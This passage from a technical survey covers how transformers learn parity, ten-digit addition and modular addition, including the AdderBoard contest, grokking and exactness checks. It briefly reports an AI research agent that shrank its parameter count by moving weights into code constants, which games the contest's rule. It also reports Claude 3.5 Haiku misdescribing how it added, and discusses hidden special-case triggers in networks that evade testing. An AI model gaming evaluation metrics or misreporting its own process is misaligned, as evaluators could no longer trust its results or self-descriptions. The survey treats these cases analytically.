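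A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, which takes weighted averages. When the attention weights are spread over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. Later layers have to magnify this small change enough to reverse the answer. They can use very large weights or layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and so enlarges small differences when the vector's entries are nearly equal. But this also magnifies the effect of small errors in the network's weights.

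Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable. They consider a transformer whose outputs are +1 and −1, and shift all its weights by a tiny random amount. For long enough inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least its average sensitivity divided by the input length n, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, so the tiny shift destroys the solution. For majority, the bound falls towards zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem does not predict this problem.

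In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the loss minima for parity became steadily sharper as inputs got longer, while those for majority and the other functions were much flatter and changed little. When a transformer did learn the parity of 25 bits, its loss dropped suddenly just as the sharpness rose. This sharpness also helps explain why a transformer that has learned parity on short inputs tends to fail on longer ones, since any small error in its weights matters more as the length grows. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends this work by linking functions that depend on products of more bits to greater curvature in the loss.

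The theorem describes the loss around a solution but does not prove that training cannot reach it. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in most language models each position attends only to earlier ones. Even so, the theorem would lead us to expect mistakes like GPT-5.2's wrong answer for the parity of 11000, which it gave without written working.

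Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) claim in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* that gradient descent also fails to learn the majority of an unknown set of bits. This is hard to accept because each relevant bit is correlated with the majority, while irrelevant bits are not. With 31 relevant bits, the correlation is about 0.14 for each. Averaging over 10,000 examples measures each bit's correlation to within about 0.01, which is enough to identify the relevant bits. The proof also appears to contain an error. One of its lemmas implies that if 60 of 100 bits are 1, about half of all sets of 50 of those bits contain at most 25 ones, whereas the true share is about 3%.

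### Teaching the steps

Training on intermediate answers removes most of the difficulty of learning parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, break a parity of k bits into k − 1 parities of two values each. The first steps combine pairs of these bits, and later steps combine pairs of earlier results until one value remains. The transformer outputs the result of every step, and the loss measures the error in each one.

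With 64 input bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 of them. A network trained on the final answer alone gets no guidance until nearly the whole choice is right. With intermediate steps, the network only has to find the right pair among at most 94 earlier values at each step. That leaves at most 4,371 possibilities, and the gradient for the right pair stands out. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient step can teach a simplified one-layer transformer all the steps at once, if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. This requires teacher forcing, in which each step receives the correct earlier results during training instead of the network's own.

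The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. With 32 relevant bits, the network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately and output values near zero. The network with teacher forcing learned the parity. A network that had the intermediate labels but worked from its own earlier results failed, because errors in the first steps spoiled the later ones. Adding a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked solved this problem.

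Hahn and Rofin find that having the transformer write out intermediate steps also removes the fragility. If it keeps a running parity, each step combines one new bit with the previous result, so each step depends on only two values, however long the input is. The minima stayed flat even for inputs of about 300 bits.

Partial help can be enough to make parity solvable. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one value in a three-bit parity leaves the learner an easier two-bit problem. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) trains a one-layer transformer on a related task, equivalent to checking whether a string begins and ends with the same letter. This check is a two-bit parity, so applying the trained network repeatedly gives the parity of a whole string without further training.

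The intermediate labels are easy to supply when every bit counts, because anyone can compute the running parity. When the relevant bits are unknown, someone must identify them before writing the labels, and Gaussian elimination can identify them from little more than n examples.

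## Ten-digit addition: weights set by hand and weights found by training

Changing one digit of an addend usually changes only one or two digits of the sum, whereas flipping any one bit reverses a parity. Each digit of the sum depends mainly on the two digits in its own place, and on lower digits only through a carry. Training can therefore produce a network that gets most sums right but still fails on the rare ones where a carry passes through many digits. A public contest in 2026 compared the sizes of the smallest adders that people could design by hand and the smallest they could train.

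Entrants in the contest, AdderBoard, try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, started it after giving two AI coding agents the same instructions. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters (weights), and Codex trained one with 1,644. The contest has one list for networks whose weights the designer sets directly and another for networks whose weights must be found from data by a general-purpose training method.

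An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must generate its answer one digit at a time, using the digits it has already generated as input, and the surrounding program may not contain any code specific to addition.

### How a few weights can add

The network has to match up digits in the same place, add each pair and pass on the carries. The following design does all three, using tricks that appear in many of the contest entries.

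Suppose the input gives each number with its lowest digit first, which the rules allow. Ten digits, a plus sign, ten more digits and an equals sign come before the answer, so digits in the same place are always 11 positions apart. If the position codes cycle through 11 points on a circle, those digits share a code, and attention can find them by matching codes. One attention head averages the two digits in the place the network is about to fill, and doubling that average gives their sum.

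A second head attends to the place one lower, reading the input digits a and b and the answer digit z already written there. The value of a + b − z is 0 or −1 if that place produced no carry, and 10 or 9 if it did. Any threshold between 0 and 9 therefore detects the carry, and the network needs no digits from places below that one.

Adding the carry gives a total s between 0 and 19. If s is 10 or more, the network must subtract 10. Two ReLU units are enough to detect whether s is 10 or more, because ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is 0 for whole numbers up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. To turn the resulting number v into a choice of digit, the network gives each digit d the score 2dv − d², which is highest for the digit closest to v. The table shows the steps for 47 + 85.

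| Place | Input digits | a + b − z, one place lower | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 and 5 | – | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 and 8 | 7 + 5 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | – | 4 + 8 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Writing a digit also rounds v to the nearest whole number, so small errors do not build up from one digit to the next.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a very different design with 36 parameters. The network reads the highest digit first, and its attention scores include a penalty that grows by ln 10 with each position from the start of a number. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each digit counts ten times as much as the next. The weighted total of the digits is therefore the number, up to a scale factor, and the network stores the remaining sum as a single value. It writes the largest digit that fits, subtracts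 it from the remaining sum and continues.

The hand-set design depends on a value that needs 11 accurate decimal digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic provides about seven, so the design works only in double precision. Its designer doubts that training could find these weights, partly because the very large output scores would probably make training unstable.

### The two lists

The table shows the smallest entries on each list in mid-April 2026, along with the tenth and the largest.

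| Place on the list | Parameters, weights set by hand | Parameters, weights found by training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 62 |
| 2 | 12 | 67 |
| 3 | 20 | 83 |
| 4 | 27 | 86 |
| 5 | 28 | 89 |
| 10 | 66 | 262 |
| Last | 197 | 6,080 |

Both records have since been beaten, or had already been beaten by networks not on the list. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) described a trained network with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI research agent had designed a five-parameter network in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. The network has two attention heads that use an 11-stop position code, and a smooth step that detects carries. Ganesan gives the previous best as ten parameters under strict counting, or six under a disputed count.

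Such small totals depend heavily on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts each distinct number once, however many parts of the network use it, and doesn't count fixed position codes. The 11-stop circle therefore adds nothing to the total, although the network relies mostly on it to line up the digits. Counting every non-zero entry in the 36-parameter design's matrices would give 95.

Ganesan's agent exploited this in its next session, when it "reached one parameter" by moving four weights into constants in the program's code. Counting constants that act as weights brought the total back to five. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with a stricter rule, which also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to its *About the Addition Competition*. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten numbers that stay fixed throughout training.

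The difference between the lists is still too large for counting rules alone to explain, but it doesn't show that training needs at least 57 parameters. The trained record fell by a factor of about 100 as people found better methods, and nobody has proved a lower limit. Zarechnev estimated that training requires 1.43 times as many parameters as setting the weights by hand, based on designs with 36 to 40 parameters. The 57-parameter trained network is more than 11 times the size of the five-parameter hand-set one.

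### Training a 57-parameter adder

Zarechnev's network has one layer and one attention head, and reads the lowest digits first. It represents the ten digits as equally spaced points on an arc of about 69 degrees. Three parameters determine the ten points. A single matrix of ten numbers prepares the digits for attention, helps choose the output digit and forms part of the feedforward layer.

He reached this design in twelve steps from an earlier network with 242 parameters. At each step, he looked for weights that had become nearly equal or nearly zero, and built that pattern into the next version. He could not plan the steps in advance. For example, sharing one set of scaling weights across the network reduced accuracy to 61.5% in a version with 170 parameters but did no harm in one with 74.

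The choice of training examples mattered as much as the architecture. Training began with short numbers and moved to longer ones. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev also made 80% of the early examples rich in carries, then reduced that share on a fixed schedule. An earlier version had removed these examples whenever accuracy passed 90%, which made accuracy fall until the examples returned, and the cycle repeated.

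About one run in ten succeeded with the earlier method, while all three runs of the 74-parameter network succeeded with the new one. Three runs is a small sample, but at the old rate, the chance of three successes in a row would be about 1 in 1,000.

As with parity, accuracy on complete sums rose suddenly. In a typical run, the network got almost none right for the first 20,000 to 40,000 steps, although it predicted more than half of the individual digits correctly. The share of correct sums then rose above 90% within a few thousand steps. The 57-parameter network made this jump at step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

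The trained network partly resembles the hand-set design. It needs two hidden units to handle carries, and with only one it got 60% of digits right. Zarechnev attributes its extra parameters partly to scaling weights that training needed, and partly to softer thresholds, which need more weights to approximate a sharp threshold. The network got all 10,010 test sums right, but he does not prove that it is exact.

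### What a perfect test score proves

If a network fails on a fraction p of all pairs, it passes 10,000 independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^10,000. This drops below 5% when p exceeds about 0.03%, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. But there are 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, so a network with a failure rate of 0.03% could get a perfect score and still fail on 3 × 10^16 pairs.

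Long carries are an obvious place for such failures. An incoming carry crosses a place only if the two digits there sum to nine. If they sum to less, the carry stops, and if they sum to more, that place produces a carry anyway. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to nine, so a carry becomes ten times rarer with each extra place it crosses.

| Places that a carry crosses after the one where it starts | Expected number in 10,000 random sums |
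|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4,050 |
| At least 3 | 32 |
| At least 5 | 0.2 |
| At least 7 | 0.001 |
| All 9 | 0.000005 |

The AdderBoard checker therefore also tests ten fixed edge cases, which include boundary values and the longest carries. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, for example, the carry has to cross every place, so a network that can't pass a carry that far will fail. But 45 billion pairs have a carry that starts in the ones place and crosses all the others, so passing a few of them cannot rule out errors on the rest.

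The 0.03% bound also assumes that nobody has adjusted the network to suit the test. The checker always uses the same random sums, and entrants can run it before submitting. Someone who keeps changing a network until it passes can no longer rely on the bound, although testing on fresh random sums would restore it. Ganesan's five-parameter network passed on three different sets of random sums.

Earlier adders show that the concern is realistic. Papazov and colleagues point to the Neural GPU of 2015, which added random binary numbers 100 times as long as those in its training set. Researchers later found that it failed on long carries and on numbers with repeated digits. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that calculates the digits in parallel streams and found that it also did badly on a rare kind of sum.

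In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to judge whether a proposed binary sum is correct, to see how hard rare errors are to find. They trained 150 networks each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. The networks first had to pass two checks without error, each based on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger test set, 1 of the 8-bit networks, 10 of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks still made errors.

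The ten faulty 10-bit networks made a median of five errors each on about 3.1 million test inputs, and no two failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen tests, one for each network, would have exposed them all. Without knowing where the errors were, a tester would need about 3.01 million random tests, or about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten networks.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove that choosing tests cleverly cannot always solve this. Suppose a transformer judges sums correctly, and a designer adds one attention head and six numbers of working space per position. The extra parts can recognise one particular value of the first input number and force a fixed verdict whenever it appears, which will be wrong for some of those inputs. A 34-bit number, about as long as ten decimal digits, has 17 billion possible values, so there are 17 billion faulty variants.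 Each test uses only one first number, so it can expose at most one variant. Ruling out every variant from inputs and outputs alone would take at least 17 billion tests.

The theorem is about networks that could exist, most of which training may never produce. An adder with only ten parameters also has little room for hidden special cases.

### Attention as a soft lookup

In the hand-set adder, attention works as a table lookup. Each position has a key, a list of numbers that acts as an address, and a value, the stored content. The position doing the lookup has a query. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The result is the weighted average of all the values, so every position contributes a little, unlike in an ordinary table lookup, which returns only the matching entry.

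If the right cell's score is 10 higher than every other cell's, it gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight as each of them. That gives it 96% of the total weight among 1,000 cells, but only 2% among a million.

If the correct cell contains a 7 and the others average 4.5, the lookup returns 6.9 from the smaller table, which rounds to 7, but 4.55 from the larger table, which rounds to 5. An AdderBoard input has only about 34 positions, so a lead of 10 leaves less than 0.2% of the weight on the wrong cells.

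A larger lead postpones the problem without removing it. If no score can exceed another by more than D, the largest weight among n cells is at most

e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

For any fixed D, this approaches zero as n grows. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers whose internal values stay within fixed bounds must blur in this way on long enough inputs. So a network can look up table entries almost perfectly at the lengths it was trained on but fail on much longer inputs.

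One remedy is to multiply the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the table's length. To get 99% of the weight among a million cells, the right cell's score must exceed the others by 18.4, only about twice the 9.2 needed among 100. Veličković and colleagues instead sharpen the softmax when the network runs, by an amount that depends on how spread out the weights are. Replacing softmax with argmax puts all the weight on one cell, but the choice of cell then has no useful gradient for training.

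### A computer compiled into weights

Argmax lookups are enough to run whole programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), published on 11 March by the AI company Percepta, describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C code can be compiled to. The transformer takes a program's instructions as input and writes out the result of each one, looking back at earlier results as needed, so it never calls an outside tool.

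The transformer can only add to its output, so it stores memory as a growing record of writes. The cell with address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). (The post omits the minus sign, without which the highest address would always win.) The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

This value is highest when j equals i, 1 lower for the neighbouring addresses and 4 lower for addresses two away. Argmax therefore picks the correct address from a table of any size.

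These keys would also largely prevent blurring under softmax. The scores fall so quickly with distance that the right cell would get about 56% of the weight, however long the table was. Making all the scores ten times larger would raise this to 99.99%. The bound on blurring doesn't apply because the scores can grow without limit as the addresses get larger. Numerical precision is the limit instead, since ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million. This makes j² reliable only for addresses up to 4,096.

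Two-number keys also make lookups fast. Each key is a point in a plane, and the highest-scoring point is on the outer boundary of the set. A program that keeps track of this boundary can find that point without checking every cell, in time proportional to the logarithm of the record's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 output tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The transformer ran a conventional Sudoku solver and completed a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. The answer is correct if the solver's code is correct and the interpreter and its arithmetic are exact.

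This result is evidence about what transformers can represent, but it doesn't show that training could find the weights, because a compiler generated them from a known interpreter. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a personal blog post on austegard.com written largely by an AI agent, describes a small reconstruction with 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights that matched a reference program on every test. When the agent tried to train a similar network, the network learned to fetch both numbers for an addition but did not reliably learn to add them.

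The general idea predates Percepta's work. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), which Papailiopoulos co-wrote, shows how to choose weights so that a transformer with a fixed number of layers executes programs when run in a loop. *ALTA* (2025) provides a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. Percepta mainly adds speed, which makes runs of millions of steps practical.

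### When training provably gives exact arithmetic

The earlier proof by Back de Luca and colleagues does cover training. It shows that ensembles of very wide networks learn binary addition and multiplication exactly with high probability, provided the training data contain the individual steps of the calculation instead of complete sums.

This addition algorithm repeats one operation. In every place, it adds the two bits, keeps the last digit of the sum, and moves any carry one place left. For 7 + 1, the bits are 0111 and 0001. The first round gives a partial sum of 0110 and a carry of 0010, the second gives 0100 and 0100, and the third gives 0000 and 1000. The fourth gives 1000, which is 8, with no carries.

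Each place needs four training examples. Three cover the combinations 01, 10 and 11, and the fourth covers moving a carry to the next place. The combination 00 needs no example because its output is zero. Adding two ten-bit numbers therefore takes 40 examples. Multiplying them takes 210, and the trained ensemble runs for up to 430 steps.

In each example, all the other places are empty. The encoding gives every combination its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The input for 11 is therefore not the sum of the inputs for 01 and 10, as it would be if the network received the raw bits. Because the encoding already identifies the combination in each place, the network only has to learn which output goes with it. This removes much of the difficulty of learning from ordinary sums, where training must find both the relevant combinations and the order of the steps.

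A real input has many occupied places, so examples that don't match also affect the output slightly. This interference is too weak to change the answer once the outputs of many networks are averaged and rounded. Back de Luca and colleagues checked the predicted average numerically for addition and multiplication. They also trained real networks, each with 50,000 hidden units, but only on the simpler task of rearranging bits. They leave open whether exact learning is still possible when the examples overlap, or when the network has to infer the steps from partial records of a calculation. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network learned from complete sums, but no theorem covers its training.

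### Learning from a record of the work

Papazov and colleagues come closer to inferring the steps from a partial record. They trained a small network to control a pen on a grid. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves the pen to a neighbouring cell. The training data record what an expert program read, what it wrote and where it moved at each step, but not the internal state it used to keep track of the calculation. The grid can grow as needed, so the network doesn't have to store long numbers in its memory.

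The controllers for decimal addition were trained on 250 such records, with numbers of at most three digits. Several of them then passed every test on numbers with 5,000 digits. The tests included adding two numbers made entirely of 9s, which takes 50 million steps. Success depended on the training schedule, and longer training did not always help.

The training examples alone cannot explain this success. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller that behaves correctly on every sum of the training length but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, while the expert needs 11. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the faulty controller, yet most of those still passed the tests on long numbers. The researchers do not know what about the training method favoured the general rule.

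They also prove that no general method can calculate, for every pair of controllers, how long the tests must be before agreement on them guarantees that the two always agree. Their proofs of exactness are therefore about the discrete controllers they extracted from the networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and a program checks the individual transitions. The proofs cover numbers of any length, including pairs of unequal length. Extending them to the original networks also requires assuming that the networks' internal values never drift far enough to change an action. The experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

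## Modular addition: exact answers from real-valued waves

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum of 113 or more wraps round, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all, which is impractical for ten-digit addition. Small networks can learn this task exactly, using sines and cosines instead of digits and carries.

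### Grokking

In the usual experiment, every number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs of numbers, about 3,800. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the training set but failed on most of the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, a name that Alethea Power and colleagues introduced in 2022.

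Grokking depended on limited data and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 20% or less had not generalised after 40,000 passes. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simpler solutions, the networks memorised the training pairs but never generalised.

The change inside the network was much more gradual. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that the finished network relies on, then measured how well earlier versions of it would have done using only those waves. This score started improving thousands of passes before the jump. The general method had been developing alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came as weight decay removed those answers. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress during the long plateau in learning parity.

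### Adding angles

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 at equal intervals round a circle. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. Wrapping round needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the identities taught in school:

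cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is a whole number. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The last layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. Other random starting weights led to other frequencies. To test this account, they deleted waves from the network's output. Deleting any of the five greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

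### How several waves widen the lead

The rounding margin here depends on the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. With one frequency, the lead is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full circle. That wrong answer scores −0.99 on the wave with k = 35, so it falls far behind when the two waves are added. The table shows how the lead grows as more waves of equal strength are added.

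| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Score of the nearest rival | Distance to that rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 48 | 0.53 |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 16 | 2.41 |

Argmax gives the right answer as long as errors change every score by less than half the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. With one wave, an error of 0.0008 could be enough to change the answer, but with all five, the answer stays right even if scores are off by as much as 1.2.

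The trained network's output scores contain errors, but these are too small to change any answers. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% had made the network slightly worse.

The lead that a single wave gives the right answer shrinks with the square of the modulus. For a modulus of a million, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, too small to detect in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, six random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance of a lead above a tenth of the right answer's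 score when the modulus is 113. Thirteen are enough when the modulus is a million. In the paper's trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

### Checking every input

The network's average test loss is too low for it to have got any test pair wrong. If it got a pair wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total loss. There are about 8,900 test pairs, so a single mistake would make the average at least about 0.00008, over 300 times the reported value. The network also gets every training pair right, so it is exact on all 12,769 pairs.

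Grokking does not always lead to an exact network. For some networks, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With the mildest dropout, the networks averaged 99.7% accuracy over all pairs, or about 40 wrong answers each.

Showing that the network is exact for modulus 113 does not show that a network for a larger modulus would be exact. The network has no input unit for 113 or any larger number, and its waves repeat every 113 steps, so a larger modulus needs a new network and a new check. By contrast, checking the Game of Life circuit's local rule once covered grids of every size.

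### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint's angle is either the average of the two angles or a half turn away from it. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of a + b in both cases, because the half turn becomes a full turn.

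The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and the signal is weak. With modulus 59 and k = 1, for example, the midpoint of two numbers 29 apart is only 0.027 from the centre of the unit circle. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not nearly opposite at the others.

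Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the network's middle layer doubles the angle by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how it does so. Each ReLU unit in the layer has its own phase φ, which shifts the wave it responds to, and it affects the output with a phase of 2φ. The phases are spread round the whole circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. Up to a scale factor, the exact area is

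∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score for candidate c.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, which works modulo 59, the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. The network still gets all 3,481 input pairs right. If its four main waves had equal strength, the right answer would score about 2.1 higher than the runner-up, out of a maximum of 4, and errors of this size are far too small to close that gap. Yip and colleagues also computed an error bound from the weights, without trying every input, but it guarantees only that the error is below 48% to 70%.

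The outputs of this pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula because most units carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when the midpoint is near the centre.

Researchers still disagree about whether clocks and pizzas are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer of units, the "clock" network arranged the inputs in the same flat disc as the "pizza" network. They found this disc in both designs over many training runs and concluded that the clock circuit does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each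 wave narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and only the right answer scores highly on every wave. Testing a network on every pair of inputs shows whether it is exact, whichever description is best.

### Why training finds waves

A suitable network can represent the solution to modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), by Andrey Gromov, gives a formula for weights that solve the task with waves. More recently, researchers have studied why training arrives at such weights.

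*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training to a lottery among the frequencies in each unit. At the start, each unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The researchers prove that, when the starting weights are small, these frequencies grow independently within each unit. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. Its growth also accelerates, so one frequency soon dominates the unit.

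Each unit's scores contain errors that depend on its phase, but most of these errors cancel when the units' phases are evenly spread. He et al. calculate what remains in an idealised network whose units square their inputs and cover all frequencies equally. For modulus 113, the right answer scores 55.5 on a suitable scale. If the inputs a and b differ, 2a and 2b (modulo 113) each score 27.25, and all other candidates score −1. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, scores about twice as high as the false peaks at 87 and 100.

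To explain the delay, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and that the remaining error keeps strengthening the useful waves. The right answer's score on each test pair improves smoothly, but the network's output becomes correct only when that score exceeds the score of every wrong answer. If many pairs reach this point at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

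Their theory follows one wave at a time and assumes squared loss. It predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, so halving either should double the delay. They trained networks with thousands of combinations of the two settings, and the delays followed this rule when weight decay was weak. Too much weight decay stops the network from generalising, or even from fitting the training data.

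Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the delay from how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights to a critical size. They set the formula's constants using one combination of settings, then tested the formula on 26 runs with other settings, whose delays varied by a factor of 41. The average error was 17.7%. In six further runs, they either switched off weight decay or held the overall size of the weights fixed once the network had memorised its examples. None of these generalised, while all three unmodified runs did.

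Training loss can stay nearly flat during this progress. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, using steps of fixed length even when the gradient was small. During a period they had chosen in advance, every network's test accuracy rose from zero to at least 90%, while its training loss varied by less than 8%. They also prove that a network can learn while its loss is nearly flat, but their proof covers only specially constructed starting weights. Neither their theorems nor those of He and colleagues show that training from ordinary random weights will produce an exact network, so each trained network still has to pass the full check.

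### How language models add

Language models do ordinary rather than modular addition, but finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on sums used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast ones to determine remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. The position along the helix indicates a number's size, and the angles repeat with periods such as 10 and 100. The paper concludes that the models add by rotating these angles, as in the clock method.

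In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway computed the sum as roughly 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

If the last digit is exact, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. With a larger error, the nearest number ending in the right digit is wrong by at least 10. GPT-5.2's wrong answer for 127 × 82 has the right last two digits but is off by 100. A similar mechanism for multiplication could produce this kind of error, but Sato's test recorded only the model's answers. The three studies of addition examined models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may work differently.

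## How approximate procedures fail on chosen inputs

The modular addition networks had so few possible inputs that researchers could test them all. When a network has too many inputs to test and is right on most of them, its failure rate depends on who chooses the inputs. A network that fails on one input in a million will seldom fail on random inputs, but someone who finds a failing input can make the network fail every time by reusing it.

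Researchers call a network "robust" if it withstands inputs chosen to make it fail, but the word can mean either that the network is correct on every valid input (exactness) or that a small change to the input has little effect on the output (stability). A circuit can have one property without the other. An exact parity circuit is as unstable as possible because flipping any relevant bit changes its answer, while a circuit that always outputs 0 is perfectly stable but gets parity wrong on half of all inputs.

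A network's answer should stay the same after a small change to its input only if the right answer does. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are altered, so a classifier's answer should not change. In a discrete task, altering one symbol may change the right answer, so anyone who tests a network on altered inputs has to know the right answer for each one.

### Cues that depend on how the questions were drawn

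Even without an attacker, generating questions differently can expose failures. The transformers in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* received a list of facts and if-then rules about a person and had to decide whether another statement followed. The researchers first set the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, by hand so that each layer after the first applied the rules once, and this version solved every problem.

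They then trained the same architecture on 560,000 problems from one of two generators. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The label-first generator chooses which statements are true and then draws facts and rules to match. Either can produce any problem in the task. The table shows accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs. The last row uses a label-first generator adjusted to give more alternative proofs.

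| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Adjusted label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

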